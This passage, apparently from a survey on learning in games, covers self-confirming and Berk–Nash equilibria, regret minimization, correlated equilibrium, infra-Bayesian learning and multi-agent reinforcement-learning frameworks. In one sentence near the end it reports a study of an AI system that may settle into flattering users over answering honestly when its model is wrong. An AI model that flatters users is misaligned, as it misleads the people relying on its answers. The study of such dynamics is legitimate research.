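Now suppose that neither firm knows it has a rival, and each believes that the price will be 12 − 2q if it produces q. Each therefore produces 3 and expects a price of 6. Because both produce 3, the price is 6 in every round, as they expected. But both firms are wrong about the price at every other level of output. With the rival producing 3, the real price is 9 − q, so a firm could produce 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. Kalai and Lehrer's result that play resembles a Nash equilibrium under perfect monitoring does not apply, because these firms do not see each other's output or know how it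 affects the price.

A single player can get stuck in the same way. In a bandit problem, another of their applications, a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who has early bad luck with the better machine may rationally give up on it, and then gets no more evidence about it.

Kalai and Lehrer show that in repeated play, players who maximize their expected payoffs given their assessments converge to a subjective equilibrium. Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem may explain why, since it can apply to a player's own observations even if the player has no hypothesis about rivals.

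### Mistakes about what nobody tries

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a similar situation for players who know they have opponents. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about how the others play. These beliefs must be right about the play that occurs, but they can be wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes.

Suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma each defect in the first round and then copy the other's last move. Each believes that the other always defects, and no strategy does better than theirs against such an opponent. Both therefore defect forever, and each correctly predicts the other's every move. Because neither ever cooperates, neither learns that the other would respond by cooperating in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player that always cooperated would get 0 in the first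 round and 2 in every later one, for a discounted total of 18 instead of the 10 it gets from mutual defection.

A little doubt that the other player will always defect would not change the outcome. Suppose a player gives probability p to the other's real strategy and the rest to permanent defection. The best test is to cooperate once, defect in the next round, and watch how the other responds. If the other always defects, the test lowers the player's total by 1, to 9. If the other responds with cooperation, the player can establish lasting cooperation, for a total of about 17.3. The test is worth making only if p is above about 12%. A player with a p of 10% never makes the test, so it never learns that cooperation was possible, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

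To an outside observer, these two players seem to be in the Nash equilibrium where both defect whatever happens. With three players, mistakes of this kind can produce an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses an example that works with these payoffs. Players 1 and 2 each get 1 if both keep an agreement. If either breaks it, player 3 decides which of them gets a payoff of 3, and the other gets nothing. Player 3 cannot tell who broke the agreement.

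If player 1 thinks that player 3 would favour player 2, and player 2 thinks that player 3 would favour player 1, both keep the agreement and never discover that one of them is wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, they would both be right about player 3. If player 3 favours player 1 with probability q, player 1 can expect 3q from breaking the agreement and player 2 can expect 3(1 − q). These add up to 3, so at least one of them would gain by breaking it.

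Players who know each other's payoffs have less room for such mistakes. If player 3 has the same preferred choice whoever broke the agreement, players 1 and 2 can both work out what it is. Dekel and colleagues therefore define a stricter concept, in which players expect their opponents to maximize their known payoffs until the opponents do something unexpected. Players 1 and 2 can still disagree about what player 3 would do if player 3's preferred choice depends on who broke the agreement, because each may expect player 3 to suspect a different person.

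### The closest wrong model

A player whose hypothesis class leaves out the truth may have no hypothesis that predicts even what it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, require only that a player's beliefs fit its observations as closely as its class allows. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an observation y really has probability P(y), and a hypothesis gives it probability Q(y), the divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

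D = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum covers all possible observations. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Under Bayes' rule, if one hypothesis's divergence is lower than another's by d, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of about e^d per observation. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence when the observations come from a fixed source.

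Suppose a matcher is certain that the mismatcher favours heads, but doesn't know whether it shows heads with probability 0.6 or 0.75. The matcher shows heads, and the mismatcher, having learned this, shows tails every time. The divergence is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, for the 0.6 hypothesis and ln(1/0.25), or about 1.39, for the 0.75 hypothesis, so each round multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.6. The matcher soon becomes almost certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, so it keeps showing heads and loses every round.

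This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which requires two things of each player:

- The player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs.
- Its beliefs give positive probability only to the hypotheses with the lowest divergence, averaged over the player's actions according to how often it takes them.

Because of this weighting, actions that a player never takes do not affect the fit, and its beliefs about them depend only on what the best-fitting hypotheses imply. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that a self-confirming belief must match the observations at every action the player uses, while a Berk–Nash belief only has to minimize the divergence, even if the minimum is above zero. The matcher is not in a self-confirming equilibrium, because it expects tails only 40% of the time but sees it every time.

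Esponda and Pouzo prove the following connections with the older concepts:

| Does each player's class contain the truth? | Do the best-fitting hypotheses agree about untried actions? | A Berk–Nash equilibrium is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a Nash equilibrium |
| Yes | Not necessarily | a self-confirming equilibrium |
| No | Yes or no | possibly neither |

Whether an agent's class of hypotheses contains the truth depends on how the other players act. For example, suppose a government believes that inflation lowers unemployment, when only unexpected inflation does. For any fixed public expectation of inflation, one of the government's hypotheses correctly predicts unemployment at every level of inflation. The government therefore ends up with the same policy as a government that understands the role of expectations.

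The players' models can be much simpler than the game. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026), each player fits a linear formula to the combined influence of its neighbours instead of modelling each one separately.

### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

A player can have the same problem without any opponents. In Esponda and Pouzo's main example, a monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high price, for revenue of 20. It believes that average sales at price x are a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Only a = 42 and b = 4 fit both true averages, and the monopolist does not consider those values possible.

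When demand shocks are normally distributed, minimizing the divergence means minimizing the average squared error in expected sales, weighted by how often the monopolist charges each price. The next table shows what the monopolist comes to believe.

| What the monopolist charges | Closest model of sales | Expected revenue at price 2 | Expected revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3x | 68 | 100 |
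| Always 10 | Several, including 37 − 3.5x | 60 (with this model) | 20 |
| 2 with probability 35/36, otherwise 10 | 40 − (10/3)x | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the monopolist always charges 2, its best model predicts sales at that price perfectly but implies that it should charge 10. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting model implies that it should charge 2. So neither price is an equilibrium by itself. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is the random mixture in the last row, where the monopolist expects the same revenue from both prices.

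In this equilibrium the monopolist is wrong about demand at both prices. It expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price but sells 34, and expects to sell 6.7 at the high price but sells 2. Its average revenue is still the 66.7 it expects, because the errors cancel when weighted by price and frequency. It could earn 68 by always charging the low price of 2.

### Does learning settle down?

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the hypothesis classes meet some regularity conditions. One condition limits hypotheses that assign zero probability to a possible event. Without this condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose action A really succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. An agent considers only two hypotheses: either A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time, or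 both succeed a quarter of the time. Its payoffs make A best under the first hypothesis and B best under the second. If the agent always chooses B, the first hypothesis fits perfectly, so it should choose A. If it chooses A with any positive probability, A eventually succeeds, which rules out the first hypothesis, so it should always choose B.

To study learning, they let players repeat a game in which each player's payoffs vary slightly from round to round in ways only that player sees. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximize their payoff in the current round. They also assume that their surroundings do not change, which is itself wrong while the other players are still learning. If the players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

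Behaviour may also never converge, which was already known for Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove a partial converse for cases when hypotheses that fit equally well agree about the actions the players take. For each equilibrium of this kind, there are priors from which the players reach it with probability 1 if they are allowed small mistakes that shrink to zero. The players become convinced early on that the equilibrium strategy is right, and following it produces more evidence in its favour. This shows that the equilibrium can be stable, but not that players with other priors would reach it.

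Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can switch between prices forever. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) notes that later work explains such cycles. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that if a single agent settles on an action, that action must be what Jin calls a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, which roughly means that it is optimal under each of the agent's models that are closest to the truth. Neither of the monopolist's prices meets this condition, so the monopolist never settles on one.

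*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a 2017 result that a patient agent's beliefs may fail to converge even when a short-sighted agent's do. It also cites Lanzani's 2025 finding that an agent can cycle because it is aware that its model may be wrong. Jin reports that Fudenberg and Mudekereza have since shown that a penalty on complex models can remove those cycles.

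Jin studies what happens when many hypotheses fit equally well. In his example, a worker has two explanations for her disappointing career that fit her results perfectly. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances don't matter, or she has ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it. On a map of all combinations of ability and circumstances, the first explanation is a line and the second is a single point. After n observations, the combinations that still fit well form a strip along the line, with a width proportional to 1/√n, and a disc around the point, with an area proportional to 1/n. The disc shrinks faster, so the worker comes to blame her lack of ability. Jin proves more generally that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on explanations that require fewer exact coincidences, unless the coincidences in a more complicated explanation need to hold much less precisely.

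This selection can cause cycles if the data from each action lead the agent to an explanation under which another action is better. Jin finds that an agent can cycle in this way even when its model class contains the truth, but only if the true parameters lie in a set to which its prior gives probability zero.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies these ideas to an AI system that can either answer honestly or flatter the user. If the system has a correct model, exactly one of the two behaviors is stable, except when there is a tie. If its model is wrong, both may be stable, or the system may keep switching between them. In *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, Zhu and Han (2026) use an existing version of Berk–Nash equilibrium for environments whose state changes over time, and describe its equilibria as solutions of linked optimization problems.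 Their learning method found the closest model in simulations.

### What a stable outcome is worth

None of these concepts guarantees a good payoff. The matcher who loses every round could win half of them by tossing a coin, and some learning methods guarantee nearly that much without a true hypothesis. How much a wrong model lowers the payoff depends on its details. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who face a progressive tax and do not realize that the marginal rate rises with income. One believes that tax is a fixed share of income, so this worker learns the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and works too much. The other believes that tax rises in a straight line with income but need not start at zero. This worker learns the right marginal rate at their own income and works exactly as much as someone who understands the tax.

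Trying more actions corrects some of these mistakes but not others. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes false beliefs about untried actions as superstitions, and players who experiment too little may never escape the bad outcomes these beliefs support. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a single act of cooperation would be enough to correct the mistake. But the monopolist keeps trying both prices and never finds the right model, because its model class does not contain it.

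In a game, a wrong model can even benefit the player who has it. Suppose that each firm in the Cournot market believes that its own output lowers the price by a fixed amount per unit, and estimates the rest of its demand curve from the prices it sees. The true effect is 1 per unit. When their outputs have settled, the firms earn:

| | Firm 2 believes the effect is 1 | Firm 2 believes the effect is 1/2 |
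|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 believes the effect is 1** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Firm 1 believes the effect is 1/2** | 18, 9 | 11.5, 11.5 |

A firm that underestimates its effect on the price produces more, and its rival responds by producing less. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies when wrong models survive such competition, judged by their holders' actual payoffs. In this market, a firm earns more with the wrong belief whatever its rival believes, so competition would favour that belief. But the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so when both firms hold the wrong belief, each earns less than if both were right.

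## Can a player do well when none of its hypotheses is true?

A matcher that tosses a fair coin in every round needs no hypothesis about the mismatcher, but it wins only half the time even against one that always shows heads. Regret minimization, a family of methods from game theory and machine learning, does better by guaranteeing a player nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's moves. A newer approach, infra-Bayesianism, keeps hypotheses but lets each describe only part of what the opponent does.

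### Comparing with a fixed action

The usual measure is external regret. If a player takes action aₜ in round t, the opponent takes bₜ, and u is the player's payoff, then external regret after T rounds is

R = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

The first sum is what the player would have earned by always taking action a against the opponent's actual moves. For example, if the mismatcher shows heads in 7 of 10 rounds and the matcher wins 2, the matcher's external regret is 7 − 2 = 5.

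James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player can make its external regret per round shrink to zero, or below, against any opponent. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give a particularly simple way to do it, which works as follows:

1. After each round, the player calculates for each action how much more it would have earned so far by always taking that action.
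2. It sets aside the actions for which this number is zero or negative.
3. In the next round, it chooses among the remaining actions with probabilities proportional to their numbers. If none remain, it may take any action.

In the example, always showing heads would have won 5 more rounds and always showing tails 1 more, so the matcher shows heads with probability 5/6.

With these probabilities, if the mismatcher shows heads next, the regret for heads rises by 1/6 on average and the regret for tails falls by 5/6. Weighted by the current regrets, these changes cancel, since 5 × 1/6 = 1 × 5/6. They also cancel if the mismatcher shows tails. The sum of the squares of the positive regrets therefore grows by at most 1 per round on average, so the expected external regret after T rounds is at most √T. After 10,000 rounds, the matcher has on average at most 100 fewer wins than it would have had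 by always playing the better side. One of the two sides must have matched at least half the time, so the matcher can expect at least 4,900 wins against any opponent. Against an opponent that always shows heads, it loses at most one round.

The matcher has to randomize to get this guarantee, because a deterministic matcher would lose every round to an opponent that computes its choice and plays the opposite. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the matcher's method and the whole history, as long as it doesn't know the outcome of the current random choice in advance.

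The guarantee is modest if no single action does well. The matcher in the first section had no external regret when it won half its rounds against an alternating mismatcher, although it could have won them all.

### When every player minimizes regret

If all the players use methods of this kind, their play approaches correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, explain it with an umpire who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

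Suppose that two drivers meet at a junction, with these payoffs:

| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The umpire never tells both drivers to go, and chooses each of the other three combinations with probability 1/3. A driver who is told to go knows that the other will wait, so going is best. A driver who is told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go. Waiting then has an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going has one of (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so this driver obeys too. Before hearing the umpire, each driver expects a payoff of 5. No mixture of the game's Nash equilibria gives both drivers this much, because no equilibrium gives them more than 9⅓ in total.

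Players can reach such an equilibrium without an umpire. In Foster and Vohra's version, each player forecasts the other's next move and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts have to be calibrated, which means, for example, that heads comes up in about 30% of the rounds in which a player gives it a probability of 30%. Foster and Vohra prove that the long-run frequencies of the players' joint actions then approach the set of correlated equilibria. They also show that a player can be calibrated whatever the other player does if it randomizes its forecasts. No deterministic forecasting method can be calibrated for every possible sequence of moves.

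Calibration is a weak requirement, and Foster and Vohra's result also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. Suppose both players in matching pennies forecast heads with probability one half in every round, and both break ties by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the matcher wins every round, so their play is not a correlated equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure reaches the same set without forecasts. A player who has just shown heads calculates what it would have gained by showing tails in all the past rounds in which it showed heads. It switches to tails with a probability proportional to this gain and otherwise repeats heads. If every player does this, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. Players who only keep their external regret low approach a larger set,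 the coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player must decide whether to obey the umpire before hearing the recommendation.

In matching pennies, the result determines how often each combination of moves occurs. Let HT be the umpire's probability for heads from the matcher and tails from the mismatcher, and likewise for the other combinations. The matcher obeys only if HH ≥ HT and TT ≥ TH, and the mismatcher only if HT ≥ TT and TH ≥ HH. Together these give HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH, so all four equal 1/4. In the long run, two players who follow the procedure therefore each win half the rounds, without a prior or a shared reflective oracle.

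The players need to know very little. In Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure, each player knows its own payoffs and sees what everyone does. Their *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes a variant in which a player knows only its own possible actions and the payoffs it has received, and does not know how many other players there are. Every limit point of the frequencies is still a correlated equilibrium.

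The conclusion is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium. The frequencies approach a set and may keep moving near it. Hart and Mas-Colell do not expect simple procedures to guarantee a Nash equilibrium, partly because all the players see the same history, which can coordinate their actions much as an umpire would.

### Opponents that react

External regret takes the opponent's moves as given, which makes it misleading if the opponent responds to what the player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns 1 more in the current round, a player's external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, so any method that keeps it low must defect nearly all the time. Against tit for tat, this is a bad result:

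| Over 100 rounds against tit for tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 102 | 200 |
| **External regret** | 0 | 100 |
| **Policy regret** | 98 | 0 |

The external regret of 100 in the second column compares cooperating with defecting 100 times against an opponent that keeps cooperating. Tit for tat would not keep cooperating. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. A method can even lower its external regret by provoking the opponent into moves against which every action does badly.

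They propose policy regret instead. It compares the player's payoff with what the player would have earned by taking the same action in every round, given how the opponent would have reacted to that action. The last row of the table shows that policy regret ranks the two strategies correctly.

No method can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose a player has two actions, and the opponent works out which one the player is more likely to take first. If the player takes that action in round 1, it gets 0 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it gets 1. The player takes that action with probability at least one half, so its expected policy regret is at least about half the number of rounds. Its external regret does not grow after the first round, because both actions then earn the same.

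If the opponent reacts only to the player's last few moves, there is a remedy. The player divides the game into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and treats the block's average payoff as the result of a single round in an ordinary regret-minimizing method. With blocks of 10 rounds, the averages against tit for tat are:

| | Previous block: cooperate | Previous block: defect |
|---|---|---|
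| **This block: cooperate** | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| **This block: defect** | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Cooperation is now better by 0.8 in either case, so the method learns to cooperate. Arora and colleagues prove that a player with finitely many actions can keep its policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3) against opponents with bounded memory, even if the player doesn't know how long that memory is. This guarantee does not cover grim trigger, because its actions depend on whether the player has ever defected, however long ago.

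*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents a player must have either high policy regret or high external regret. Against tit for tat, for example, low policy regret requires cooperating nearly always, while low external regret requires defecting nearly always. The conflict disappears if both players use methods that keep external regret low and are stable, meaning that a few recent moves barely change what they do next. But low policy regret does not guarantee a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players both end up defecting and get 1 per round. Both still have low policy regret, because the other would hardly respond to a short spell of cooperation.

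A player could also compare itself with a larger set of strategies, including ones that depend on the history. But when the player sees only the payoff of the strategy it tried, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. For the 2²¹ strategies in a game of three rounds, this square root is about 1,450.

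### Hypotheses with gaps

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a different compromise in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent assumes only that what happens at each step follows some distribution in the set. It rates each strategy by its worst-case expected payoff, the lowest under any distribution in the set, and chooses the strategy with the highest rating.

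Suppose a matcher knows only that the mismatcher shows heads in every even round. In even rounds the matcher shows heads and wins. If it shows heads with probability x in odd rounds, its chance of winning each one is at least the smaller of x and 1 − x. This minimum is largest when x = 1/2, which guarantees that the matcher wins an average of (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4 of the rounds. The guarantee holds whether the mismatcher tosses a coin in the odd rounds, follows a pattern or tries to exploit the matcher's past behaviour.

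An ordinary Bayesian would need a probability for the odd rounds too. A matcher that gave heads a fixed probability of 0.6 in those rounds would show heads throughout, and would win only half of all rounds against a mismatcher that showed tails in every odd round.

A partial description can also include the opponent's reactions, which external regret leaves out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might know only that after it cooperates, the other player cooperates in the next round with probability at least 0.9. If the player always cooperates, its expected payoff is then at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per round after the first, even though it doesn't know how the other would respond to defection.

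### Learning which partial description is true

An agent usually has to learn from experience which of its hypotheses is true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies this problem for slot machines whose payouts follow an unknown set of distributions. The measure of success is again a kind of regret, the difference between what an agent that knows the true hypothesis is guaranteed to earn and what the learner earns. In the first example above, a learner with low regret would come to win at least about 3/4 of the rounds.

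Bayes' rule does not directly apply, because a set of distributions gives an observation a range of probabilities, not a single one. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, replace it with a method modelled on a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds do not fit it, its bettor can expect to profit. But no bettor can win more than the total wealth, so bad forecasts must become rare. With N hypotheses, the sum of the squared errors stays below ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the game lasts. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12.

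The market needs another bettor to keep its forecasts from being too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a slot machine pays at least 0.7 on average, and the machine actually pays 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis has no reason to bet against the forecast. Without the extra bettor, the learner would keep overestimating the machine. The extra bettor profits whenever payoffs fall short of the forecast.

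With these forecasts, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of about √T for two kinds of problems. One is a class of slot-machine problems in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints. The other is a task that the agent repeats T times from the same starting point, where each hypothesis restricts what may follow each action. The best earlier bound for such tasks grew as T^(2/3). For a million repetitions, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, leaving aside the other factors in the bounds.

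Appel and Kosoy's methods are not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient, polynomial-time method for a special case of the linear problem, and it still achieves regret of about √T. They show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them probably does not exist. The special case is manageable partly because the learner need not identify the true hypothesis completely. If the opponent never uses some of the freedom that the hypothesis allows, the learner loses nothing by not knowing about that freedom.

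### Haggling

A proposal that originated with Kosoy applies these ideas to several agents that learn about each other. Each player has a finite set of hypotheses about the others, and each hypothesis lists the moves they might make in each situation, without giving probabilities. One hypothesis allows everything, so no evidence can refute it. The players may have different hypotheses and different priors. Each then repeats these steps:

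1. Discard the hypotheses that past play has refuted.
2. Of those that remain, find the ones that guarantee the highest payoff, and draw one of them at random according to the prior.
3. Play the best strategy for that hypothesis until something refutes it.

In infra-Bayesian haggling, two players in the prisoner's dilemma each start with the hypothesis that the other player will cooperate while they themselves defect, which would give them 3 per round. Both defect, which refutes the hypothesis, and each moves on to a slightly less ambitious one. The payoffs they demand fall until they are compatible, for example when each accepts the 2 per round that mutual cooperation provides.

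Players with compatible demands must also begin cooperating at the same time. The proposal therefore relies on "password" hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, once a player has made a particular sequence of moves, the other player will cooperate for as long as the first does. If both players happen to complete their passwords at the same time, each sees exactly what it expected, and cooperation becomes permanent.

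Only part of this has been proved. If one of a player's hypotheses is true, the player's average payoff approaches at least what that hypothesis guarantees as the player becomes more patient. The proof assumes that under each hypothesis the player can always get back to the starting situation, which excludes grim trigger. For several such players meeting, there is only a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. It predicts that in two-player games, either the players settle close to a Pareto-optimal outcome (no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other), or one of them gets only the payoff it can guarantee by itself while the other plays a best response. The second result could occur in the prisoner's dilemma if one player lowers its demands much faster than the other. That player may then fall back on the hypothesis that allows everything, and both may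 end up defecting.

With three players, haggling can also leave them worse off on average. Suppose each names one of the others. Two players who name each other get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing, but if no two name each other, all three get 1/3. Each starts by aiming for 5/12, and eventually two of them succeed. If each is equally likely to be left out, each player's expected payoff is 2/3 × 5/12, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 they could all have had.

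### What the guarantees depend on

These infra-Bayesian learners plan for the worst case only within each hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak's method tries the action that looks best given what could still be true, and the haggling players start with their most ambitious hypotheses. This is a reply to the objection that infra-Bayesianism is too cautious because most of the world is not trying to harm the agent. An agent would be paralysed if it took the worst case over all its hypotheses at once.

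Several hypotheses can also be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret does at least about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. Against a mismatcher that always shows heads, "heads in every even round" is true and guarantees winning 3/4 of the rounds, but if "heads in every round" is also in the class, the learner eventually wins nearly every round. The objection is stronger when the class lacks the relevant regularity. If the mismatcher shows heads in every even round and also in 90% of the odd rounds, the matcher could win 95% of all rounds, but a learner whose best true hypothesis concerns only the even rounds is guaranteed only 3/4.

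Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens realizability but still requires it. Kosoy and Pathak say explicitly that the class must contain a true hypothesis, though it may leave much unspecified. The hypothesis that allows everything is always true, but it guarantees a payoff of only 1/2 in matching pennies and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. A player gets more only if the others' behaviour fits one of its more specific hypotheses.

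In matching pennies, this avoids the contradiction that Bayesian players face. Exactly one player wins each round, so the matcher and the mismatcher cannot both have true hypotheses that guarantee more than 1/2. But both can have the hypothesis that allows everything, and both can achieve what it guarantees. In the prisoner's dilemma, two learners can do better than 1 each only if each one's behaviour fits a more favourable hypothesis in the other's class. The passwords are meant to make this happen, but no one has yet proved that they do. Kosoy and Pathak regard the grain of truth problem as open, despite the progress with reflective oracles, because no one has found a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own learner.

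## How do game theory and reinforcement learning separate agents from environment?

Regret-minimizing players treat an opponent's moves as part of an environment that doesn't react to them, whereas haggling players form hypotheses about how the opponent will reply to them. Researchers often choose between treating the opponent as environment and as an agent when they pick a mathematical framework, because each framework represents things that make decisions separately from things that follow fixed rules.

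### Players and Nature

Game theory's general model of a situation that unfolds over time is the extensive-form game, a tree of possible histories written as ⟨N, H, P, p₀, I, u⟩. N is the set of players, H is the set of histories, and P specifies who moves after each history. When Nature moves, p₀ gives the probability of each move. I groups the histories that a player cannot tell apart, and u gives each player's payoff for each complete history. Unlike the players, Nature has no payoffs and chooses no strategy, and its probabilities are part of the rules.

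Nature's probabilities are fixed in advance, but they can depend on the history, as the chance of drawing an ace depends on the cards already dealt. A modeller who knew exactly how an opponent learns could therefore remove that opponent from the list of players and assign its moves to Nature. The remaining player would face the same problem, but the model would no longer connect the opponent's behaviour with what the opponent wants.

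Wyeth and colleagues write a game as a single function that does not include the players' strategies. It takes everything the players have done and seen so far, together with their current actions, and gives the probabilities of what each player will see and earn next. The researchers point out that reinforcement learning's "multi-agent environment" and game theory's "infinite extensive-form game" are both names for this function.

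### One decision-maker or several

Most of reinforcement learning starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), which has only one decision-maker. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of rewards and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. Adding a discount factor γ gives the tuple ⟨S, A, p, γ⟩. The function p covers everything except the agent's choice. The state must have the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything about the past that affects the future.

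Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view "solipsistic", because other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed Markov games instead. A Markov game with k agents is ⟨S, A₁, …, Aₖ, T, R₁, …, Rₖ⟩, where S is the set of states and each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and rewards Rᵢ. A single rule T gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and every agent's action. If all but one agent have only one possible action, the game is an MDP. If there is only one state, the agents play the same payoff table repeatedly.

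Littman considered only two players with opposite interests, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* extended his approach to two-player games in which both can gain.

An agent may also be unable to see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations Ω and a function O that gives their probabilities, and the agent keeps a probability distribution over the hidden states. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds models of the other agents to the hidden state. For agent i facing agent j, the resulting interactive POMDP is ⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩. A contains the combinations of both agents' actions, and ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ pairs each physical state with each possible model of j.

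A model of j contains what j has observed, how j turns observations into actions, and how the environment supplies j's observations. It can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action, or it can describe j as a rational agent with beliefs about i, which may include beliefs about i's beliefs. To keep this manageable, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit how deeply these beliefs nest. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats others' actions as noise, a level-1 agent considers level-0 models of the others, and so on.

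### One learner in four descriptions

Suppose that the opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma starts by cooperating in 90% of rounds, then gradually shifts towards whichever action earns it more. The four frameworks describe it as follows:

| Framework | Where the learner appears | What the player is assumed to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Extensive-form game** | As a second player, whose way of learning is one of its possible strategies | The tree and, in most textbook analyses, both players' payoffs, but not the other's strategy |
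| **MDP** | Inside the function p | The current state and its own past rewards; it may have to learn p |
| **Markov game** | As a second decision-maker with its own rewards | The state and, in Littman's method, the other's past actions, but not how the other chooses |
| **Interactive POMDP** | As a model in the hidden state, including the learner's memory | The rules, and a prior over models of the learner |

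Whether the Markov property holds in the MDP depends on what counts as the state. If the state is only the last round's moves, the property fails, because those moves do not determine how likely the learner is to cooperate next. If the state is the whole history, the property holds, because the learner's strategy gives a probability of cooperation after every history. But there are over a million possible histories after ten rounds, and the player never meets the same one twice, so it cannot learn what usually follows a history by waiting for it to recur.

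In the interactive POMDP, the player can work out what the learner has probably concluded so far and how the next round will affect those conclusions. This requires the player's prior to include a suitable model of the learner.

### When the environment learns

If a player treats its opponent as part of the environment, the reward for an action is an average over the opponent's possible moves. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, gives the general formula, which here becomes

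R(a) = Σ u(a, b) π(b),

where u(a, b) is the payoff in the table and π(b) is the probability that the opponent takes action b. At first, cooperating earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average. If the opponent's rate of cooperation falls to 20%, cooperating earns only 0.4, although no rule of the game has changed. The average reward for defecting falls from 2.8 to 1.4. The environment is no longer stationary, which means that the same action in the same state no longer has the same probabilities of each result.

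Many learning methods estimate an action's value from past results. Suppose the player tries both actions early on, estimates cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 2.8, and starts defecting. As the opponent changes, the estimate for defecting falls towards 1.4, but the estimate for cooperating stays at 1.8 because the player has stopped testing it. The player then goes back to cooperating and gets 0.4.

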